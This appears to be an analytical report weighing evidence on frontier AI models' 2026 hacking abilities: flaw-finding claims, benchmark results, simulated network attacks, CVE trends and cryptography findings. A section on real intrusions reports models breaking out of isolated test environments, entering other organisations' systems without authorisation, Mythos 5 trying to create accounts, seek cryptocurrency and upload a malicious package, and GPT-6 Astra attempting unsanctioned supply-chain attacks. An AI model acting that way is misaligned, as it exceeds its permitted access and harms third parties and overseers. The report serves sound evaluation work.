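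Repetition did not solve the problem of false alarms. The first run with Gemma had reported 30 findings as valid. clearbluejar compared all of them with the source code and found one real defect, which was unrelated to the Mythos flaw. An extra filter used the same model to check whether an attacker could reach each problem, and it cut the 30 findings to five. It also kept the Mythos flaw in all five trials when clearbluejar supplied that finding separately. The five remaining findings still needed checking by hand, and clearbluejar did not say whether they included the real defect.

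The OpenBSD flaw was in code that Niels Provos had added in 1998. In an August 2026 post for APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, Provos described a free system that coordinates several AI agents. An early version, using Anthropic's public Sonnet 4.6, found the flaw by reading the old code but did not demonstrate it. With "some manual steering" from Provos, Opus 4.6 then reproduced the crash on a running copy of OpenBSD.

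Provos already knew the answer and could have given it away without meaning to. The later results don't have this weakness. After improvements, the system reported previously unknown flaws or significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one project, the downloadable model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw and produced a test that confirmed it. Provos withheld the projects' names while their maintainers worked on fixes, so outsiders could not yet check the findings. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus.

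A smaller downloadable model could not run the system, and Provos used the stronger Opus 4.7 to assess how serious the 18-year-old flaw was. Provos concluded that a model's quality limits what a system can get out of it, but that downloadable models had become good enough for this work.

### One flaw in curl

curl is a program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars, televisions and servers, in more than 20 billion installations. Its lead developer accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never received it. Instead, someone with access scanned curl's 178,000 lines and sent a report. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, wrote that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives, because they concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described,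 and one was an ordinary bug with no effect on security.

The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg was pleased to have these but concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was noticeably better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of their findings had become CVEs.

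Stenberg himself pointed out that this comparison was flawed because the earlier tools had removed the easier bugs, leaving fewer for Mythos to find. Fort later reported that AISLE had found six more vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos had missed. This result does not show which underlying model is better, because AISLE's system and the single Mythos scan may have involved very different amounts of work. Fort also counted all four of the rejected Mythos findings as false positives, although Stenberg had classed one of them as a bug.

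Tests on Firefox had the opposite result. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities it found while testing Mythos on Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A browser is much larger than curl and offers attackers more ways in. The comparison between the two Firefox versions is not controlled either, because Mozilla may have put more effort into the later search.

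Stenberg wrote that AI tools were "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, and that all modern models were good at it. He disputed the claim that Mythos was far better than the rest, but limited his criticism to what he had seen in one codebase.

### Which parts of the claim and the rebuttal stand

Others repeated AISLE's first result without mentioning its conditions. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models, but that sentence left out that the models had been given the relevant code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* credited "small open models" in its headline, though one of the two studies it covered had used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which are neither small nor open. The article itself did report both the use of isolated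 code and the false alarms on the repaired version.

By June, Schneier was saying in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. The replications can't support his claim, because they show only that other models can find some of the flaws Mythos found. Mythos may still find more flaws or need less help. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Schneier also appears to be an adviser to AISLE.

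Anthropic and AISLE both had a commercial interest in their claims. Anthropic charges for Mythos and offers a code-scanning product, and a model too dangerous to release attracts publicity. AISLE sells a system, so it gains if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. These interests are a reason to prefer results that maintainers have confirmed, and both companies have some. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* counts three FreeBSD security advisories for each company in spring 2026. This shows that AISLE could find flaws in the codebase Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE's count comes from its commercial system and a human researcher, so it is little evidence of what a small model can do alone. Fort also did not claim to have matched Mythos at writing exploits.

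Anthropic's central claim, that Mythos found a very large number of real and sometimes very old flaws, is well supported. The severity ratings were too high. The claim that it found flaws in every major operating system and browser is harder to verify, because the public dashboard covers only open-source software and some of those systems are closed-source. None of these replications reproduced the other half of the FreeBSD result, in which Mythos went from the initial request to a working exploit without help.

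AISLE was right that useful discoveries did not require Mythos. AISLE's kernel scan and Provos's new findings are better evidence for this than the eight-model test. The stronger claim, that small models could already do what Mythos did, has not held up. The small models needed a narrower search or a person to sort through the false alarms, and they did much worse on the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

It remains uncertain how far ahead Mythos was at finding flaws, because outsiders have had no comparison on equal terms. An August benchmark, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, came closer by testing Mythos and other models on the same known flaws. Mythos placed 15th of 17 for the share of flaws it found. But the benchmark covered only one type of web flaw, and Mythos ran inside a product set up to look for many types. Semgrep also used an AI model to grade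 the Mythos results and fixed rules to score the others.

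## April to June 2026: measuring how large the advance was

By June 2026, outside tests had shown that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the model about seven months ahead of the trend set by earlier models. Its advance in finding flaws was much harder to measure, because large companies published many more serious flaws that spring than before but were also spending far more on the search.

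### The AI Security Institute's first results

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos before its release and published the scores in April. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute averaged five runs, each of up to 50 million tokens.

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, starting after the attacker has got inside. The aim is to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the work includes stealing login details, moving from machine to machine and taking programs apart to see how they work. The agent had a simple design and standard hacking tools. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten runs, and it averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged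 16.

Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic priced Mythos at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so a run that reached the limit would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discounts. A higher limit would probably have raised the scores, because Mythos was still completing more steps as it approached 100 million tokens.

The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. It couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

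Some readers took these limits as evidence against Anthropic's claims. Quinn wrote in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, published on DIGIT, that the model's performance fell short of the "AI-doomsday scenario" the company had implied. But a test without defenders can't show whether a model would succeed or fail against them. Quinn also suggested that Mythos failed the Cooling Tower range because it lacked skills, but a newer version completed the range within weeks.

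### Two versions under one name

At the end of April, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared this with three of ten for Mythos and called GPT-5.5 "nearly as good" at finding and exploiting bugs. GPT-5.5 did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Bruce Schneier made a stronger claim in the title of his 13 May post on Schneier on Security, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The institute's tests require a model to find weaknesses in practice systems, but a score for finishing an attack doesn't measure how well the model finds unknown flaws in source code.

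The same day, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported new scores. The institute had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos, a copy of the model saved later in development, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 had now finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, and no model other than Mythos had finished Cooling Tower.

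According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April. People who called the two models equal had read the published scores correctly, but those scores came from an earlier version of Mythos than the one in use.

The new range results are still weak evidence that Mythos was better, because ten runs is a small sample. If two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as six against three more than a third of the time. The first comparisons relied on a gap of three against two, which is even weaker evidence.

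### Tests that had run out of hard tasks

The models also looked alike because both scored near the maximum on the older tests. The institute estimates how long an expert would need for each task in its suite of shorter hacking tasks. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

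That calculation doesn't work when a model hardly ever fails. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and all six once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this low limit so that it can compare models over time, but admits that it understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a task length.

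Other evaluators had the same trouble. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

Two harder benchmarks appeared in May. On one of them, *ExploitGym*, the best agent used Mythos. The table shows how many flaws three models exploited with standard defences off, and how many of those exploits they could repeat with the defences on.

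| Software | Flaws | Mythos Preview: off / on | GPT-5.5: off / on | Opus 4.6: off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 / 25 | 71 / 10 | 12 / 0 |
| V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | 38 / 17 | 27 / 3 | 2 / 0 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 / 3 | 22 / 8 | 1 / 0 |
| Total | 898 | 157 / 45 | 120 / 21 | 15 / 0 |

Mythos exploited ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading public model two months earlier. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was much smaller, and GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider an especially important sign of advanced ability. These totals count only attacks that used the flaw the agent was given. Agents often broke in through a different flaw, and when those attacks are included, Mythos scored 226 and GPT-5.5 scored 210.

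The two models were also tested differently. Anthropic ran the Mythos tests and gave the model an extra file of instructions. One AI judge checked whether Mythos had used the right flaw, while two checked GPT-5.5's attacks. The Mythos judge had made two mistakes in 58 trial cases, both times accepting an attack on the wrong flaw, so Mythos's 157 may be slightly too high.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the other new benchmark, uses known flaws in V8 and separated the models much more clearly. It keeps every standard defence on and limits each attempt to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. A spending limit would have penalised expensive models, and a time limit would have penalised models on slow servers.

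Mythos exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice. Under the same conditions, none of the eight public models succeeded on any flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded once, when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding program. An automatic check confirmed each success, so the result didn't depend on an AI judge. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it was measured on only one piece of software.

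### Fifteen benchmarks on one scale

In June, Epoch AI researchers and a guest author, Timothée Chauvin, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single measure called the Cyber-ECI. The work appeared in a series whose articles give their authors' views and not necessarily those of Epoch as a whole, according to the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

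The difficulty in combining benchmarks is that few models have taken all of them, and 50% on one may be harder to achieve than 90% on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the general measure that the Cyber-ECI adapts, deals with this by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can then be placed on one scale, as long as other models connect their tests.

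The formula assumes that a good enough model would score 100%, but some benchmarks contain tasks that nobody can solve. The researchers therefore divided each benchmark's scores by the highest score they thought possible. They set this maximum at 65% for ExploitGym, because some of its flaws can't be used to run code, and at 95% for CyberGym, because some of its descriptions are too vague.

A cap matters most near the top of the scale. Suppose one model scores 90% and another 94%. If 100% is possible, their odds of success are 9 to 1 and about 16 to 1, which is a modest difference. If only 95% is possible, the odds on the solvable tasks are

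90 ÷ (95 − 90) = 18 to 1 and 94 ÷ (95 − 94) = 94 to 1,

so the second model is far ahead. A small error in the cap can therefore change the result a great deal on a nearly saturated benchmark. The researchers suspected that their cap for CyberGym was still too high, and the later audit by Ding and Wu gives some support to that. The *ExploitGym* cap mattered less, because no model was near it. Any value from 50% upward gave similar results.

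Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the results since early 2025 and calculated when it would reach each model's score. It would reach Mythos's score about seven months after the model's release, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the old pace, a model this capable would therefore have arrived around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The slight overlap between the intervals is not a reason to consider the models equally far ahead, because part of the uncertainty concerns the line itself, which is the same for both.

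Much of the jump came from four sources: *ExploitGym*, *ExploitBench*, the institute's ranges, and SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 programs that manage money on the Ethereum blockchain. Anthropic created SCONE-Bench and reported that Mythos had exploited every flaw tested. Two of the four sources, including this one, depend on runs by the company that sells the model. However, the index left out the newer version's three successes on Cooling Tower because the institute hadn't published the average number of steps. Epoch's conclusion that Mythos was "much better than GPT-5.5" at writing exploits is well supported for V8. Mythos's lead was smaller on other software, and it had no lead on the Linux kernel.

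### More flaws, and more money to find them

No unsaturated public benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code. Epoch's review instead counted the CVEs rated high or critical for 21 large software makers and open-source projects. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The review describes these organisations as companies that had used Mythos. But the data set it uses, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), includes them because they make widely used products and regularly publish CVEs. The rise therefore does not come from comparing companies that had access to Mythos with companies that did not.

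The same data set also covers every other organisation that publishes CVEs. The increases below are relative to the monthly average for 2025.

| Month | High and critical CVEs, all organisations | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 1,634 | |
| January 2026 | 2,035 | 25% |
| February 2026 | 1,905 | 17% |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 79% |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 57% |
| May 2026 | 3,247 | 99% |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 152% |
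| July 2026 | 5,421 | 232% |

The figure for March, the month before the announcement, was higher than April's. This doesn't rule out Mythos as a cause, because Anthropic and some partners were already using it. But other AI tools were also finding flaws by then, and the timing can't separate their contribution from that of Mythos.

The counts also depend on how organisations report flaws. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs fixed in Firefox 150 into three CVEs, so its largest batch of AI discoveries barely affects the total. In 2024, by contrast, Linux began assigning CVEs to thousands of routine fixes. The counts use publication dates, which can be long after discovery. The security company VulnCheck found that only 9.8% of the flaws in Anthropic's open-source project had reached a maintainer after five months.

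The main rival explanation is greater spending on the search for flaws, since any competent model would find more of them if thousands of people suddenly started using it to look. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, enough for at least 8,000 runs as large as those on the institute's range. OpenAI had a similar programme. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

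To separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger budget, someone would have to run Mythos and an older model on the same version of the same software, inside the same system, with equal amounts of money, and repeat this at several budgets. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written each report would then count the distinct, real flaws. Both models would have to start from the unrepaired code. Otherwise the easy flaws would already be fixed when the second model ran, as they were when Mythos ran on curl.

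Suppose the older model finds 40 flaws for $10,000 and 90 for $100,000, while the newer one finds 60 and 180. A company that switches models and raises its budget from $10,000 to $100,000 at the same time finds 4.5 times as many flaws, 180 instead of 40. But on the same budget, the newer model finds only 1.5 times as many at $10,000 and twice as many at $100,000.

None of the public evidence in Epoch's review included such an experiment. The closest was a private Anthropic test on open-source programs, in which models had to find a flaw and exploit it as far as they could. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash 76.7% of the time, and Opus 4.8, a newer model than Opus 4.6, did so 61.5% of the time. Mythos Preview's lead is real, but much smaller than the *ExploitBench* results would suggest.

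### What the partner companies saw

Anthropic reported in May that its partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws in a month, and that several were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. These reports are valuable because the partners knew their own code and could check the findings. But the partners had also received free credits, and some sell security products.

Mozilla gave the most detail. In *The zero-days are numbered*, it called Mythos "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, though Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human couldn't have found.

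The 271 Firefox bugs found with an early version of Mythos can't be compared directly with the 22 found earlier with Opus 4.6, because Mozilla built a new search system between the two searches. Mozilla's later post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Grinstead, Holler and Braun, 2026), says Anthropic sent it the first set of bugs in February. Mozilla then built a system that had the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, and developed it using Opus 4.6. Even with that model, the system found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla could then use Mythos in the same system as soon as the new model arrived.

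Mozilla credits both the models and the system, and says that each better model improved every stage of the work. Its April figures give a rough idea of how much each contributed. Of 423 security fixes, about 308 came from Mythos and about 37 from other models in the same system. The rest came from outsiders or older methods. Mozilla doesn't say how much searching each model did, so the eightfold difference may partly reflect which model Mozilla used most.

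Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla rates a bug high when it shows typical signs of a memory error, whether or not anyone has written an exploit, and an attacker usually needs several bugs to take over the browser. The records also showed that Mythos repeatedly tried one known way out of Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that contains a compromised web page, and failed because Mozilla had changed the design to block it.

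The internet services company Cloudflare ran Mythos on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Its report, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), comes closer to a fair comparison because the company also ran other leading models in the same system. The other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but fell short in combining several small bugs into a working attack, which Mythos could do. Cloudflare also found that Mythos gave clearer steps for reproducing a bug and hedged less, so staff spent less time deciding whether a reported bug was real.

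Cloudflare didn't publish counts for the other models and said that a clean comparison was difficult. Still, its account matches the benchmarks in showing a larger advance in exploitation than in discovery. A model that can write an exploit can also prove that a suspected flaw is real, which may be why Mythos produced fewer false positives.

The other reports in Epoch's review are less specific. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Mythos. Amazon's cloud division said only that Mythos was better than earlier models and had helped it find "additional opportunities" to strengthen well-tested code.

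Epoch concluded in its review that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos was better mostly because it produced fewer false positives and judged severity better. The claim about earlier models is fair, although two of the examples, AISLE's test on isolated functions and the curl scan, are weak support for it. The claim about severity is doubtful, given how often reviewers lowered Mythos's ratings of open-source flaws. Mythos may still have judged severity better than earlier models did, even if its ratings were unreliable.

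### Revisions after June

On 22 July, Epoch AI updated its index in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an article about an intrusion by OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol was now also far above the old trend. The AI Security Institute had found that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, could consistently take over its simulated company network.

In May, the institute was unsure whether Mythos and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. By July, a second developer had made a large jump, which makes the faster trend more likely. That jump also shows that "seven months ahead of trend" was a poor guide to how long Anthropic's lead over its competitors would last, though the finding that Mythos was ahead of GPT-5.5 still stands. Freely downloadable models were further behind. The institute and Irregular placed GLM 5.2, one of the strongest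 of these, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Epoch first reported that the 21 organisations' total of serious flaws in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. In a later version, Epoch AI (2026) raised that earlier record from about 440 to 490, because organisations keep rating and amending CVEs after publication. June's total of around 1,550 was about 3.2 times the revised record, and July's total of around 2,500 was about five times. Epoch now says that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the rise. Across all organisations, the monthly count of serious flaws reached 8,492 in October, by which time defenders were using several models of this class.

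In May, *ExploitBench* showed a clear difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on it, so the benchmark could no longer measure further improvement. By December, the AI Security Institute had moved on to a simulated network with stronger defences.

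## August to December 2026: hardened test networks, real intrusions and encryption

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Over the summer, models from four AI companies had entered real organisations' systems during tests. These events disproved several dismissals of AI hacking ability, but no model in the institute's test had to hide from a security team. That autumn also brought rumours of broken encryption and a $6.3 billion theft, and within weeks outsiders examined the role of AI in both.

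### Zero Energy

Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that the institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending themselves, reviewed the design. The institute deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but left none in Zero Energy.

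GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. An unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

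Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of reliability on this network. A model with a success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they can't show how often the model would succeed on others.

The change from "never" to "always" probably exaggerates the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row and the model can't retry a failed step. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in

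0.8^20 ≈ 1%

of runs. At 99% per step, it completes about 82%. On Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, the difference was large but less dramatic. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

Some coverage contrasted the fastest run, which took five hours, with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need. The fastest run also took only about a third of the median time.

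The $168 covers only the use of the model. An ordinary customer could not have bought the same result, because the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users.

The range had automated security controls, but nobody watched for the attack or responded to it. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no login details, but the institute treats them as having started with a foothold inside the network.

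Constantin's claim that the model "broke into" the network is therefore too strong. The runs show that it could take over a hardened network once it had a foothold inside. The error does not affect the comparison with the range that Mythos completed in April, because that attack also started from inside. The next version of Zero Energy will test outside and inside starting points separately.

### Which dismissals it overturned

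Zero Energy disproves the objection left open by the April test, that AI agents succeeded only on weakly defended networks where the testers had planted a way through. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", but the agency had helped with the range, so it was not a fully independent judge.

The institute also found that both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as calling this "original and experimental security research", which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The finding contradicts the view that agents can only combine existing tools, an objection critics had raised to the GTG-1002 campaign. The critics may still have been right about that campaign,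 which took place in 2025 and used older models.

The test does not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access after a defender responded, or cause real damage. Some of Irregular's shorter tasks cover evasion, but the overall score combines evasion with other skills. The institute has tested only OpenAI's models on this range, so it is also unknown how other companies' models would do.

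None of these gaps shows that the models would fail, and the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". The two Astra models have already saturated the range, so it can now distinguish between them only by speed and cost.

### Intrusions into real systems

Zero Energy was a simulation, but models had already entered real systems by accident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

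Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs and three models: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

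Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, CNN reported. In September, Google confirmed intrusions by Gemini. The Indian Express described them as the hacking of three companies.

The models reached the internet in different ways, which affects what the incidents show about ability. OpenAI's models first had to break through their isolation, which was itself an attack. The Claude models in Anthropic's cases had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Forkast names the testing partner involved as Irregular, the company that ran the FrontierCyber tests.

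Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that, in a separate incident, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test for which the AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the limits of that test, and GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them.

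The incidents show that the models could break into real systems, but not how reliably. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This is not a success rate, because the models' task was to attack practice systems, and runs without an internet connection could not have reached real ones. The figure also leaves out any failed attempts to enter real systems.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the four companies' models mostly got in by basic means, including reusing exposed login details. These real targets were often easy to enter, and Zero Energy, though hardened, was a simulation. Together, the intrusions and the Zero Energy test make it more likely that a model could break into a well-defended real organisation, but in neither case did a model do so.

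The incidents did show persistence. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, reports that Mythos 5 discovered in one exercise that it could reach the real internet, then spent hours trying to create accounts and find cryptocurrency. It also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic changed its explanation as it studied the records. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). By September it had judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It also signed an agreement giving the evaluation group METR access to the records and to employees for an independent investigation.

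The AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested whether GPT-6 Astra would behave similarly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes scenarios in which other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were at risk. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This is evidence of what the model would attempt, but weak evidence of what would succeed, because a simulated attack can work without any real system being vulnerable.

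### Attacks by criminals and states

In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was a reasonable argument against predictions of an immediate wave of AI attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) notes that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found.

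Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two November statements don't necessarily conflict, because AI-assisted attacks can increase without a similar rise in attacks overall if criminals use AI in attacks they would have made anyway.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new abilities. The attackers combined widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency judged that these tools made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale. The attacks are evidence that criminals had adopted AI, but not that they could do what the Astra models had done on Zero Energy.

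### The lattice results

At the end of November, AI and security researchers spent several days speculating about a "bombshell" in encryption, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic reported that one of its unreleased Claude models had found a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some of the mathematical problems behind lattice cryptography.

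A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography hides a secret in such a grid so that it is very hard to find without the key. The US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, depend on lattice cryptography. NIST chose them because future quantum computers could break much of the cryptography now in use.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, published its assessment the same day. Anthropic had shared the results with several members two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack needs "vastly more computation" against the two standards than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach.

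An attack can be faster in theory and slower in practice because the theory concerns how the work grows as the problem gets larger. For a lattice made of a fixed number of components, each of size n, the time the new attack takes grows roughly as

n^(c × log n),

where c is a constant. This eventually grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^(n/2), but a large c can make it far worse at small sizes. The table uses an invented c of 20 and logarithms to base 2 to show the effect.

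| Component size n | Older attack, 2^(n/2) steps | New attack, n^(20 × log n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 | 2^3,920 |

In this example, the new attack becomes the faster of the two only somewhere above n = 4,096, where neither is feasible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components. CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the two standards.

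Computer programs have checked the proofs, as The Record reported, so the mathematical result is sound. CIRG calculated the estimate for real keys separately, with help from AI models. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and says the main question is whether those improvements will make the standards in use easier to break.

Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and other papers in the set strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure that the new attack exploits. But Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use, had fallen. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

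The claim that AI had broken encryption was therefore false for the lattice results, and much of the press avoided making it. Otto (2026) called the research "not a reason to worry" in the headline of *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, and Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, told readers not to panic but to move to the new standards now.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

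On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They have not named the affected systems or published their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are or how much of the work the models did. Some indirect evidence supports their claims. The US government, which had received the details, referred to the discoveries on 2 December when it urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away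 to the first half of 2027, an expensive step that they would be unlikely to take just for publicity.

Even together, the two announcements do not show that Claude broke the new standards. The lattice attack concerns those standards but is impractical, and the undisclosed weaknesses are in older cryptography. The practical importance of those weaknesses is not public.

### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's own investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

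Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post in November that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to the victim, Binance. The other steps did not need AI. In GTG-1002, by contrast, the attackers brought the AI and used it for most of the intrusion.

Under Segal's distinction, the $6.3 billion does not measure what AI can do for attackers. To estimate AI's contribution, an investigator would have to determine whether the thieves could have taken the money without the hijacked tool. AI's part was small if they could have used another route, but essential if the tool gave them access they could not otherwise have obtained, even though it was only one step among many.

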